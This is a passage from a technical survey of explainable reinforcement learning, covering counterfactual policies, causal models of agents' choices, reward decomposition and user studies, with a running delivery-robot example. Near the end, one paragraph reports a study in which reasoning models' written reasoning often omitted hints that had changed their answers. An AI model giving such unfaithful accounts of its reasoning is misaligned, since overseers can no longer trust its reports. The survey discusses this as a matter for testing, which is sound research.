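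where J(π) is the average return of the new policy, R is the target and π₀ is the original policy. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two policies' action probabilities differ, averaged over the states visited. The constant k sets the weight of that difference.

The program runs the current policy for several episodes, estimates its return and adjusts the network to reduce the total. The KL term can stop the policy from reaching a distant target, so the program replaces π₀ with the latest version after every few updates. This lets the policy reach distant targets, but the program then penalises distance from a recent version instead of the original, so the final policy is not guaranteed to be the closest to the original.

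In LunarLander, the original policy averaged a return of 50. The version with a target return of 100 descended more evenly and landed between the flags, while the version with a target of 0 started fast, fell freely and landed outside them. By comparing these versions, a person can learn how the original policy differs from a better or worse one.

Deshmukh and colleagues say that targets closer to the original return needed fewer updates, but their CartPole results include an exception. Lowering a policy's return from 368 to 250 took about 1,340 updates of π₀, while lowering it to 50 took only 108. The number of updates is therefore a poor guide to how large a change is. They also prove that if the target is the highest possible return, their procedure is equivalent to trust-region optimisation, a common way of training policies in small steps, so the "explanation" in that case is the result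 of further training.

With a low battery, the robot averages 4.00. Suppose someone asks for the smallest policy change that would lower this average to 3. The robot could take the long route after either 42% of "blocked" readings or 9% of "clear" readings. The second change is smaller, with a KL divergence of about 0.06 compared with 0.22, because a mistake after "clear" loses 17.98 and one after "blocked" loses only 5.83. The answer shows where departing from the policy does the most harm. No change could raise the average to 5, because the robot's policy is already the best available.

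Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, propose replacing the target return with a target behaviour. They define a *behaviour measure* as any function that assigns a number to a policy, with a higher number meaning that the policy shows the behaviour more strongly. For tailgating, the number could be the average probability that a driving policy does not slow down, taken over a fixed set of scenes where another car is close ahead. The adapted objective is

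|m(π) − m*| + k × KL(π₀ ‖ π),

where m(π) is the policy's score on the measure and m* is the desired score. It needs no rollouts, because a program can calculate m directly from the policy's action probabilities in the fixed scenes. Rachum and colleagues have not implemented this adaptation. They warn that several policies may be equally minimal, and that the result can depend on where the search starts.

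Suppose the robot always takes the short route after one "blocked" reading with a low battery, and an engineer wants to reduce that probability from 1 to 0.1. The KL term depends only on the probability that the new policy gives to the original action, so it is the same however the remaining 0.9 is divided between the long route and a second reading. Yet choosing the long route lowers the expected score by 5.83, while choosing a second reading lowers it by only 0.5. Without rollouts, nothing in the objective favours the second reading.

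### A different outcome in the same episode

On one delivery, the robot had a low battery, its sensor read "blocked", it went short and it got stuck, for a score of −10. To find out what the long route would have scored on that same delivery, an engineer can follow Pearl's three steps:

1. *Abduction.* Use what happened to infer the background facts. Only a blocked corridor gives −10, so the probability that the corridor was blocked rises from 0.66 to 1.
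2. *Action.* Replace the robot's choice with "go long" and leave everything else as it was, including the corridor and the battery.
3. *Prediction.* Calculate the result. The long route on a low battery scores −9.

The long route would have been better by 1, but the robot could not have known that the corridor was blocked, so this does not show that it chose badly.

If the robot had got through and scored +10, the same steps would show that the long route would have been worse by 19. After one "blocked" reading, this case has a probability of 0.34, and the earlier case, in which the long route would have been better by 1, has a probability of 0.66. The average difference is 0.66 × 1 − 0.34 × 19, or about −5.8, which equals the difference between the two routes' expected scores when the robot had to choose. Oberst and Sontag prove in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural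 Causal Models* (2019) that, in general, the counterfactual differences averaged over all episodes equal the expected difference between the two policies. They use this to break down the average into individual cases that an expert can review.

Some answers remain probabilities even after abduction. Suppose the engineer asks what would have happened on that delivery if the battery had been high. The robot would have taken a second reading, but because that reading never happened, the engineer can't infer whether it would have been wrong. With the corridor blocked, the reading would have been "blocked" with probability 0.9, and the robot would have taken the long route for a total score of 3.5. Otherwise it would have taken the short route and got stuck, for a total of −10.5. The expected score is 2.1.

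### When the answer depends on assumed noise

Abduction is easy in the robot's corridor because the score reveals the only hidden fact that matters, but it is harder when chance affects what each action leads to. An engineer might ask whether the poorer sensor considered earlier would also have read "blocked" on the delivery where the robot got stuck. When the corridor is blocked, the original sensor reads "blocked" 90% of the time and the poorer one 80%. If the poorer sensor fails every time the original does, plus some other times, the probability is 80/90, or 89%. If they never fail together, it is 70/90, or 78%. The engineer cannot find out which case holds by testing the two sensors separately.

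The engineer could settle this by mounting both sensors on the robot. The same approach doesn't work for actions, because an agent can take only one at a time. A Markov decision process specifies the probability of each next state under each action, but not how the result of one action relates to the result another action would have had.

Oberst and Sontag illustrate the problem with four possible outcomes:

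| Outcome | Probability under the action taken | Probability under the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

One way to model chance is to lay the outcomes end to end along a line from 0 to 1, give each a length equal to its probability, and pick a random point. Suppose outcome 2 occurred. If the order is 1, 2, 3, 4, the point lay between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, outcome 3 covers that stretch, so it would certainly have occurred. If the order is 1, 2, 4, 3, outcome 4 covers the same stretch and would certainly have occurred instead. Both models fit the table perfectly, and no data could show which is right.

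The first answer seems odd because the alternative makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves the probability of outcome 2 unchanged. Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers by requiring *counterfactual stability*. If outcome i occurred, the alternative could have led to a different outcome j only if it multiplies the probability of j by more than that of i. Here, the factors are 1 for outcome 2, 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so the result could have changed to outcome 4 but not to outcome 3.

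Their Gumbel-max model satisfies this condition. It selects the next state as

the s with the largest value of log P(s | state, action) + gₛ,

where each gₛ is an independent random number from a particular bell-shaped but lopsided curve, the Gumbel distribution. Choosing the largest value reproduces the original transition probabilities exactly. To answer a counterfactual question, a program draws many sets of these random numbers, keeps the sets that would have produced what actually happened, and uses them again with the probabilities for the alternative action. In the four-outcome example, this gives a 77% chance that outcome 2 would have occurred anyway and a 23% chance of outcome 4. The two line models gave outcome 2 no chance at all.

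The Gumbel-max model is an assumption about the environment. Oberst and Sontag say that data cannot distinguish it from any other mechanism with the same probabilities. They knew of no other model that satisfies counterfactual stability and can represent any set of discrete probabilities, but they did not prove that there is none. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) extends the same type of equation to agents' observations and actions, so its answers depend on more assumptions of this kind.

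Tsirtsis and colleagues use the Gumbel-max model to find the best alternative to a past episode that changes at most k of its actions. Their algorithm works backward from the end of the episode. For each state, number of remaining steps and number of changes still allowed, it compares keeping the decision-maker's action with switching to the best other action, which uses up one change. It weights the possible next states by their counterfactual probabilities, which are their probabilities given what happened in the real episode. For the stuck robot with k = 1, the best alternative replaces "go short" with "go long". They also applied the method to records of cognitive behavioural therapy. The algorithm is guaranteed to find the best alternative only if the noise model is right.

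Tsirtsis (2025), in *Strategic and counterfactual reasoning in AI-assisted decision making*, extends this approach to continuous states using bijective causal models. In these models, each noise value leads to a different next state, so the observed next state determines the noise exactly. This removes the uncertainty from abduction, but the form of the model is still an assumption.

Reviewing individual counterfactual predictions can expose faults in a policy that average estimates hide, even when the predictions are wrong. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and learned a treatment policy from data that left out blood glucose and diabetes. Standard estimates rated the new policy above the one used to treat the patients, although it was much worse. The counterfactual estimates were just as optimistic, but they also identified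 the 10% of cases in which a patient had died and the model predicted survival under the new policy. In one such case, the full record showed that the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick discharge because it had no glucose data.

### Testing counterfactual answers

Researchers can test counterfactual answers in several ways without asking users, and each test misses something.

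| Test | What it checks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Whether the stated change really produces a different action or the target result | Whether this is the alternative that the person asked about |
| Distance | How small the change is | Whether the change is possible, and whether the units are sensible |
| Reachability | Whether some sequence of actions leads to the counterfactual state | Whether an unreachable state would explain the rule better |
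| Stability across runs | Whether repeating the search gives the same answer | Errors that every run repeats |
| Agreement with a simulator | Whether a simulation of the alternative gives the predicted result | Errors in the simulator, and the choice of noise model |

Whether a method appears stable depends on what is compared across runs. Deshmukh and colleagues ran COUNTERPOL three times for each target in the simpler tasks, and the returns were usually close to the target and to each other. But policies with equal returns can act very differently, so this does not show that the three runs gave the same explanation. A method can also be perfectly stable for a bad reason, as in the four-outcome example, where the line model with the order 1, 2, 3, 4 always gives outcome 3.

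A simulator is the strongest of these checks for questions about interventions. In the sepsis study, running the new policy in the simulator showed how far the estimates were from the truth. However, a simulator cannot show which of the noise models that fit the transition probabilities is correct, because they all give the same average counterfactual differences and so match the simulator's averages equally well.

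Rerunning the simulator with the same random numbers and a different action replays a single episode, but the result depends on how the simulator turns random numbers into outcomes. If it divides the range from 0 to 1 into consecutive segments, one per outcome, and picks the outcome whose segment contains the random number, the answer to "What would have happened?" can depend on the order in which a programmer listed the outcomes.

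## Causal justification: what caused the action and what it was for

When the robot got stuck on a low battery, a replay could establish that the long route would have scored −9 instead of −10, but not why the robot had taken the short one. An answer to that question may contain any of the following:

- The *cause of the choice* is whatever in the policy's inputs or workings led to this action and not another. Under the six-line rule, it was the low battery.
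- The *expected effect* is what the action was likely to bring about. After one "blocked" reading, the short route was worth −3.17 on average and the long route −9.
- A *plausible story* is an account that someone composes afterwards to fit the action, for example that the robot was hurrying to meet a deadline.

A causal justification gives both the cause of an action and its expected effect. These answer the two questions that Miller takes from Dennett, "how come?" and "what for?". Both are needed, because an expected effect alone may be an advantage that had nothing to do with the choice, and a cause alone doesn't tell us what the action was meant to achieve. A false justification can sound more convincing than a true one, so we can tell them apart only by testing them.

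### Actual causes

*Causality Without Causal Models* (Halpern and Pass, 2025) describes Halpern and Pearl's definition of *actual cause* as perhaps the most prominent current account of what caused a particular event. The definition starts from the "but-for" test used in law, under which A caused B if B would not have happened without A. This test fails when a backup would have produced the same result. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle anyway, so her throw fails the test even though it broke the bottle.

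Halpern and Pearl's solution is to hold some facts as they actually were. Billy's rock never hit the intact bottle. If we keep that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. The same argument does not work for Billy, because his throw would matter only if Suzy's rock had missed, and it did not miss. In the most recent version of the definition, A is an actual cause of B if:

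1. A and B both happened;
2. with some other facts held as they actually were, B would not have happened without A;
3. no part of A meets the second condition by itself.

When the robot gets a "blocked" reading with a low battery, it goes short. The low battery is an actual cause of this action, because with a high battery the robot would have read again. The "blocked" reading is not a cause, because the robot would also have gone short after a "clear" reading.

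When the reading is "clear" and the battery is low, changing either fact alone would not change the action. The robot would read again only if both changed. By the definition above, the two facts together are one cause. An earlier version of the definition lets a fact be tested while other facts have values they did not actually have, provided that those values alone would not change the action. Under that version, each fact is a cause by itself, because changing the reading would have changed the action if the battery had been high, and changing the battery level would have changed it if the reading had been "blocked".

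The *responsibility* of a cause measures how directly it made the difference. It equals

1 ÷ (1 + k),

where k is the number of other variables that have to change before the cause matters. The low battery has a responsibility of 1 after "blocked" but only 1/2 after "clear".

An actual cause may still be useless as an explanation. Halpern and Pass cite a man with lung cancer who had worked for years in asbestos manufacturing. His job does not explain the illness to someone who already knew he worked there. Similarly, a person who can see that the robot's battery is low may need to hear about the −9 for the long route instead.

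### Reading causes from a decision process

The −9 is not part of the robot's situation, so it takes a different causal model to show that it was a cause. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, build structural causal models of the calculation that turns a Markov decision process into an action. They use two:

- *State factors.* The policy stays fixed. The factors determine the state, and the state determines the action. A program changes one or more factors and checks whether the action changes.
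- *Rewards, transitions and values.* The state stays fixed. A program changes a reward or a transition probability, recalculates the value of every state that depends on it, and checks whether the best action changes.

Both models apply to the robot if we treat its belief as part of its state. After "blocked" with a low battery, the robot goes short. Under the first model, the cause is the battery. Under the second, the −9 is a cause, because the robot would read again if the long route were worth 4. The 0.3 chance of a blocked corridor is also a cause, because the robot would go long if that chance were 0.9. All three answers are correct, and which to mention depends on the question.

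Nashed and colleagues' algorithm, MeanRESP, computes an average responsibility score for each set of variables. It tests alternative values for the set, alone and combined with changes to other variables, and adds less to the score the more of those other variables it has to change. The score is above zero exactly when the set is a cause. If there are too many combinations to test, the algorithm samples them. Sampling can miss a true cause but never produces a false one. The expected chance of missing a cause with score ρ after n samples is at most (1 − ρ)ⁿ, which is about 0.5% for a score of 0.1 and 50 samples.

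In one example from Nashed and colleagues, a robot on a grid can head for any of four goals or stop at a repair station, and it turns left at a certain junction. When the robot loses 1 point for a repair, the rewards at goals 1 and 3 are both causes of the turn. When it gains 2 points instead, only the reward at goal 3 is a cause, because the robot would stay at the station making repeated repairs and never go to goal 1. They present this as a case where causal analysis reveals a possibly badly specified objective, which nobody could have noticed from the left turn alone.

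The same junction shows that an action's purpose need not be its most likely result. Turning left had a 0.6 probability of leading towards goal 2, which carried a penalty of 50 points, and otherwise led towards goal 1, which carried a reward of 80. A search through the future states found that goal 1 contributed most to the value of turning left.

The method is exact only for tasks with a limited number of steps, and larger problems need approximation because the number of combinations grows so fast. Nashed and colleagues also stress that the method can explain why an agent chose an action but not why a chance event turned out as it did, because that requires abduction.

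A further limit, more important for deployed policies, is that changing the −9 today would not change the six-line rule until somebody recalculated it. The score is one cause of the rule, but it explains today's action only if the rule is what the calculation produces. Nashed and colleagues say that questions about changed rewards or transitions are not possible for a neural network, because the network does not expose its model of the world in an interpretable form.

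### A warning lamp in place of the battery

Suppose that during training the robot had a warning lamp that was lit whenever the battery was low. The two variables then carry the same information, and a program that fits a decision tree may pick either. It might produce this tree:

1. Is the latest reading "clear"? If so, go short.
2. If not, is the lamp lit? If so, go short.
3. If not, has the robot already taken a second reading? If so, go long. If not, read again.

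On every training delivery, this tree chooses the same actions as the original and earns the same scores. But if the bulb fails while the battery is low, the robot reads again after a "blocked" reading, as it would with a high battery. The second reading is "clear" with probability 0.339, and the robot takes the short route, now worth 6.12. Otherwise, with probability 0.661, it is "blocked" and the robot takes the long route for −9. The average is −3.88, or −4.38 after subtracting 0.5 for the second reading. Taking the short route immediately would have been worth −3.17, so the error lowers the average by about 1.2 points. If the lamp sticks on while the battery is high, the robot takes the short route after "blocked" and loses 7.39.

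While the lamp works, "it went short because the battery was low" is in one sense true even of this tree. If someone had charged the battery, the lamp would have gone out and the robot would have read again. But the battery affects the action only through the lamp, so it does not appear in the rule that produces the action. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give a parallel case in which eating fruit prevents scurvy only by supplying vitamin C, so fruit does not appear in the equation for a sailor's health.

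To expose the difference, an engineer has to change either the battery or the lamp while holding the other fixed. Halpern and Pass describe this as examining causality along one path while fixing the variables off it. Nashed and colleagues' state-factor model does this automatically because it sets each factor separately, so it would identify the lamp. Their model of rewards and values would not reveal the error, because it describes the best policy for the task and the tree is a different policy. The best policy goes short on a low battery whether or not the bulb works.

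A concept bottleneck can have the same fault. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, point out that a self-driving car's policy might activate the concept "passenger pickup" even when that concept has no effect on the action. They add a layer of concepts to a trained network and train it on three causal criteria as well as accuracy. Switching on an absent concept should not change the output (*necessity*), the active concepts alone should reproduce the expert's output (*sufficiency*), and the concepts' separate contributions should add up to the whole (*independence*). In one task, a policy uses the concepts "lead pursuit", "lag pursuit", "climb" and "dive" to steer one aircraft behind another.

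These criteria apply directly to the link between the named concept and the action, which a test of the concept's accuracy does not cover. However, the necessity criterion treats an absent concept as irrelevant, and sometimes its absence is the reason for the action. If "high battery" were one of the robot's concepts, switching it on after a "blocked" reading should change the action, and training on this criterion would penalise a correct policy for making that change.

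### What the action changes in the world

Finding the lamp shows what triggered the choice. The other half of a justification is what follows from the action. To capture this, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) introduced the *action influence model* in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*. It is a structural causal model in which every arrow between two variables belongs to an action, and each variable has a separate equation for each action that affects it.

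They applied it to an agent playing a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, with four actions and nine variables. A person first draws the graph. In one chain, building a supply depot raises the number of depots, which affects the number of allied units, which affects how many enemy units and buildings the agent destroys. A program learns the equations by regression during training, updating only those for the action the agent has just taken.

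To answer a "why" question, the program follows the arrows from the action to the rewards. Long chains would overwhelm people, so it reports only the first variable the action affects, the variables just before the reward, and the reward variables. To answer "Why not build barracks?", it also calculates the conditions under which building barracks would have been the better choice, and reports how they differ from the actual conditions. Those conditions included having three supply depots, but the agent had one. The explanation was that having more depots served the agent's goal of destroying more units and buildings.

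The usual objection to this model is that its graph must be built by hand, which Saulières names as the method's shortcoming. Madumal and colleagues reply that the direction of a causal link is much easier to specify than a full model of the game, and that researchers can test the direction against data. I think a more serious problem would remain even with a perfect graph.

The causal chain describes the game, not the policy, so two agents that build a depot for different reasons receive the same explanation. Madumal and colleagues partly address this by testing whether the model can predict the agent's next action and, separately, by trying the explanations on 120 people. According to Saulières, a follow-up by the same group, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), combines the causal chains with a decision tree that represents the policy. This comes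 closer to a full justification if the tree is faithful to the policy.

Later work learns the graph from data. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) does so without experts, but someone still has to divide the environment into variables. Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, object that the 2023 method relies on slow statistical tests. They also object to attaching arrows to actions in games with many units. Attacking units can only attack, so a viewer learns nothing from an arrow between "attacking units" and "enemy base" that they wouldn't learn by watching the game.

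CausalXRL does not link its arrows to actions. For each ordered pair of features, such as the numbers of two kinds of unit, it estimates how a change in the first affects the next change in the second, with the other features held fixed. It draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimates have the same sign. With 14 features, this took half a second, compared with 7.4 and 20.9 seconds for two methods based on the slower tests.

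Zhang and colleagues then used the graphs to predict the agents' actions. In a small strategy game, the graphs' predictions were right 86.0% of the time, compared with 80.3% for a decision tree. In CartPole, the tree was right more often, 94.1% of the time compared with 91.4% for the graphs. The comparison covers only actions for which the graph contained a cause. The researchers also simulated one game with a change based on the graph, producing more heavy units, and one of those units destroyed an enemy heavy unit. This is the right kind of check, but a single game is weak evidence.

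CausalXRL addresses the objection to hand-drawn arrows, but experts still choose the features. It also assumes that the features include every common cause of the variables it compares. If the warning lamp and the battery agree in every recorded episode, no statistical method can identify from those records which one drives the robot's actions. Zhang and colleagues describe the graphs as stand-ins for the policy's behaviour that do not recover its internal reasoning.

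Effects can also build up over many steps. *Causal Explanations Over Time* (2025) describes a method that traces causes back through earlier steps of a simple video game and arranges them in a tree, with one sentence for each variable. This method, too, must start from a causal graph.

### Splitting value by kind of reward

A chain of effects does not show how much each effect counted in the choice. Reward decomposition does. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes the basic idea: designers divide the reward into meaningful types that add up to the total, and the agent learns a separate action value for each type. If Q_c is the action value for type c, then

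Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a), summing over all types c.

The difference Q_c(s, a) − Q_c(s, a′) measures how much type c favours action a over a′.

Suppose the long route's score consists of 10 for delivering the parcel minus a battery penalty, which is 6 with a high battery and 19 with a low one. The short route has no battery penalty, so its +10 or −10 counts entirely towards the parcel. After "blocked" with a low battery, the comparison is:

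| Type of reward | Short route | Long route | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel | −3.17 | 10 | −13.17 |
| Battery | 0 | −19 | +19 |
| Total | −3.17 | −9 | +5.83 |

The robot gives up 13.17 points on the parcel to save 19 points on the battery. A reader can tell from the totals alone that the short route is better, but not that it involves this trade-off.

With many types, a full table becomes hard to read. *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Extended Reality Codec Adaptation* (2024) describes a shorter form called the minimal sufficient explanation, which keeps only enough advantages to outweigh all the disadvantages. When the battery is high, reading again after "blocked" is worse than going long by 1.317 on the parcel and 0.5 for the reading, a total of 1.817. It is better by 2.034 on the battery, so the battery alone is a sufficient explanation.

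*Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example from an Atari game in which the agent moved left without firing. For the gopher reward type, the value of this action was 0.396 higher than that of moving left and firing, while for the ground reward type it was 0.047 lower. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) further splits each value by time to show when the agent expects to collect each type of reward.

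Reward decomposition can show both what caused an action and what it was for, if the agent chooses actions by the sum of their component scores. In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023), a robot has one network for each type of reward and takes the action with the highest total, so changing one component can change the action. Scores calculated separately for a policy that does not use them, such as the lamp tree, would describe the action's advantages but would not show what caused it.

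The explanation also depends on the choice of types. If the designers had put the battery penalty and the parcel under a single type called "delivery", the robot would behave in the same way, but the explanation would no longer show the trade-off.

### Why intended outcomes have to be recorded

Even a value divided by type does not identify the events behind it. With a high battery and no reading, both of the robot's routes would be worth 4. The long route scores 4 for certain, while the short route scores 10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. The value alone does not show which of these the robot was expecting.

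Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, turn this ambiguity into a proof. They want to recover the future states that an agent expects when it prefers an action, and they construct a task with three states in which to choose:

1. The agent starts in state 0. One action leads to state 1 and the other to state 2, both without reward.
2. In state 1, the first action earns 2 and the second earns 1. In state 2, the first earns 1 and the second earns 2.
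3. The agent can therefore earn 2 through either state, so there are two best policies, and state 0 has a value of 2 under both.

The value is the same whether the agent expects to pass through state 1 or state 2, so no method that infers the expected path from the value can be right in both cases, including one that learns from other agents with similar values. Yau and colleagues conclude that, when a task has several best policies, nobody can reliably recover the intended outcome after ordinary value-based training.

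The proof concerns only what values reveal by themselves, and it depends on ties. An engineer with the policy and an accurate simulator can still run the policy forward to see what will happen, but this may differ from what the agent learned to expect if training was biased or took place under other conditions. For example, Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past games, and it stopped taking cards too early because it had learned to overestimate its chance of going over 21.

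Their remedy is to record the expected events during training. Alongside each action value, the program keeps a *belief map*, H(s, a), which lists how often the agent expects to visit each later combination of state and action, with later visits counting for less. (It is not a belief state, which concerns what is true now.) After each step from s to s′, the program updates the map by

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α × [1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a)].

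Here 1(s, a) adds one visit to the current state-action pair, a* is the action with the highest value in s′, γ is the discount factor and α sets the size of the update. Ordinary Q-learning updates the action value in the same way, but uses the reward instead of the visit.

This parallel guarantees that the two tables agree, meaning that multiplying each expected visit by its reward and adding the results gives exactly Q(s, a). If both tables start at zero, they agree at first and continue to agree after every step, because each update mixes old and new entries in the same proportions. In the three-state task, an agent that goes through state 1 has a map with one visit to state 0, which earns nothing, and one to the first action in state 1, which earns 2. The map gives the same total of 2 as before and also shows the path the agent takes.

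The guarantee does not hold for deep networks, because they are initialised with random values and so disagree from the start. Yau and colleagues train a second network to approximate the map and report that it still gives useful insight. The map also describes only what the agent that learned it expected, so if an engineer distils that agent into a tree and deploys the tree, the tree needs its own check.

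### Testing a justification

Researchers have often skipped such checks when using saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence a network's output. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents' behaviour that relied on saliency maps. Of these, 40 proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only 3 came with additional or more direct experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy.

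Atrey and colleagues tested a well-known claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels in Breakout, a game in which a player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Agents often open a tunnel at one side of the wall, and saliency maps highlight it, which suggests that they are aiming at it. If so, a tunnel elsewhere should be highlighted too. The team moved or mirrored the bricks in a version of the game that let them set every object's position. The saliency pattern around the tunnel did not move with it, even when they also mirrored the ball and paddle. This removes the evidence for aiming, but it doesn't rule out that the agent aims, because the experiment compared saliency maps and did not test where the agent sent the ball.

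Atrey and colleagues changed the state of the game because a saliency map is made by changing pixels, and blurring part of an image can produce a picture that the game could never show. The network's response to such a picture may mean little. They conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which someone then has to test.

Three tests apply to a causal justification such as "the robot took the short route because its battery was low, in order to avoid the −9."

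1. *Intervene on the named cause.* Charge the battery and keep the lamp lit. The original tree reads again, while the lamp tree still goes short, so the claim is false of the lamp tree.
2. *Check the predicted effect.* On many deliveries with a low battery and one "blocked" reading, force the robot to take each route in turn. The averages should be close to −3.17 and −9. Both trees pass, because the result depends on the corridor and the battery and not on the tree.
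3. *Compare with a random cause.* Name one of the policy's variables at random and repeat the first test. If random causes pass as often as the proposed ones, the explanations add nothing.

The comparison matters because in some situations any explanation would pass. After a first "blocked" reading with a high battery, any single change alters the original tree's action, so every possible answer passes. With a low battery, only one in three does. Across all eight states, 10 of the 24 possible changes alter the action, so a method that named causes at random would pass 42% of the time, and a 50% pass rate would be only slightly better.

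One weakness of interventions is that they can create combinations of inputs that never occurred in training, such as a lit lamp with a charged battery. A network's response to an unfamiliar combination may reveal little about how it handles familiar ones. For a tree, the cause of the action is still clear because anyone can read which variable the tree tests.

### Reasons that agents state

Some agents give reasons in words, and whether those reasons caused the action depends on how the agent produces them. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, works with agents whose designers specify their beliefs, desires and intentions. These agents choose actions by going through a tree of goals and plans, and a program reads the explanation from the same tree. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. The full explanation has six parts,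 including that a colleague with better coffee was out. When asked why it took its own card instead of a colleague's, the agent gives only two parts, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

The beliefs and goals in such an explanation are conditions that the agent used. The preferences are weaker evidence because, when several options were available, the basic method reports that the agent preferred the one it chose, which only restates the choice. Winikoff notes that designers can make the preferences more precise by adding information about values.

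Agents built on language models also write out reasons, but nothing in their construction guarantees that these reasons match what drives the action. Engineers can treat them as candidate justifications and test them by changing a fact and checking whether the action and the stated reason change together. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues ran a similar test on answers instead of actions. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and, when a hint changed the model's answer, checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Later models, or agents that act over many steps, may do better or worse, but the same test applies to them. If a language model controlled the delivery robot, an engineer could switch off the lamp while the battery was low. If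 the robot then read again and wrote that it was being careful about the corridor, its stated reason would omit the lamp, which had changed its choice.

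## Testing the four demands with people

To find out whether people understand a policy, researchers have to give them a task that they can get right or wrong. Switching off the robot's lamp only tests whether the robot's stated reasons are true. Researchers seldom set such tasks. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, of which only 16 included a user study.

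Each demand calls for a different task:

| Demand | What participants do | What researchers score | Example with the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Predict the next action from the written policy | Accuracy and time taken | The reading is "blocked" and the battery is low. What will it do? |
| Separation | Watch a failure and name the part responsible | Faults correctly located | Did it misread its battery or use a wrong score? |
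| Counterfactual reasoning | Predict what the policy would have done in an altered case | Accuracy on altered cases | Would it have read again with a high battery? |
| Causal justification | Judge a choice by what the agent knew at the time | Sound choices distinguished from lucky ones | It went short after "blocked" and got through. Was that a good choice? |

### Trust and understanding

Many studies also ask participants how satisfied they are with an explanation or how much they trust the agent. These questions measure attitudes, which none of the four demands concerns. Someone who trusted the original robot and the lamp robot equally would be wrong about one of them.

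Towers and colleagues measured attitude and understanding in the same people. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as soon as possible. For each question, 100 crowd workers saw a situation from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, then chose that agent's goal from the four. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

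| Explanation | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Participants thought they understood the description of the next action almost as well as the video, but their answers after reading the description were little better than guesses. They gave the reward forecast the lowest rating, although it led to the second-best accuracy. Their confidence was no better a guide to accuracy than these ratings. When people were "very confident" after reading a description of the next action, they were right only 20.8% of the time.

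The low scores show that a researcher who had collected only the ratings would have ranked the explanations wrongly. Saliency maps may still be useful for other purposes, since the task favours explanations that look ahead because one action rarely reveals a goal.

### Predicting the next action

The most direct test of transparency is to show people a policy and ask what it will do. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, asked 50 people to work out which action a decision tree for Ms. Pac-Man would choose in four situations, and recorded their accuracy, response times and trust ratings.

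The inputs to this tree are unnamed numbers from a neural network. In one question, feature 2 is 6,187.522, feature 4 is 765.015 and feature 12 is 6,892.513. A participant can compare these with the tree's thresholds and reach an action without knowing that the game contains ghosts. The test therefore measures the readability of the tree's structure but not of its variables.

It is also unclear which tree the participants read. The worked example in *ReShap* tests features 13, 7 and 11 against thresholds of 0.81, 1.97 and 20.08, which do not match the questions. The questions fit a tree in a very similar earlier paper, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), which describes a study with 30 participants who had training in reinforcement learning. It is therefore doubtful that the two papers are independent evidence. The trees printed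 in *ReShap* also have only three levels, while its performance figures come from the full trees.

In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested explanations written by a language model. They distilled the agent's policy into a decision tree, extracted the path that led to the current action, and asked the language model to explain the action from that path. Twenty-nine participants watched an agent in a simulated search-and-rescue mission, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted again.

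The odds of a correct prediction were about 4 times as high with these explanations as with none, so someone who would otherwise be right half the time would be right 80% of the time. Accuracy with these explanations did not differ significantly from accuracy with a human expert's. The odds with these explanations were 14 times as high as with explanations that the language model wrote from examples of the agent's behaviour, and 18 times as high as with the tree's path turned into text by a template. These ratios suggest that people predicted worse with either of those two alternatives than with no explanation.

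The template result matters for transparency because the text contained the tests that led to the action. However, those tests explain the current action, and participants had to predict the next one. The language model may have helped by inferring a goal from the tests, such as exploring every room before clearing rubble.

Participants' preferences did not match their performance. They liked the tree-based explanations no better than those written from examples, though some admitted in interviews that the example-based ones did not fit the agent's strategy. They also could not reliably detect false statements, so an explanation can help readers predict and still contain errors they do not notice.

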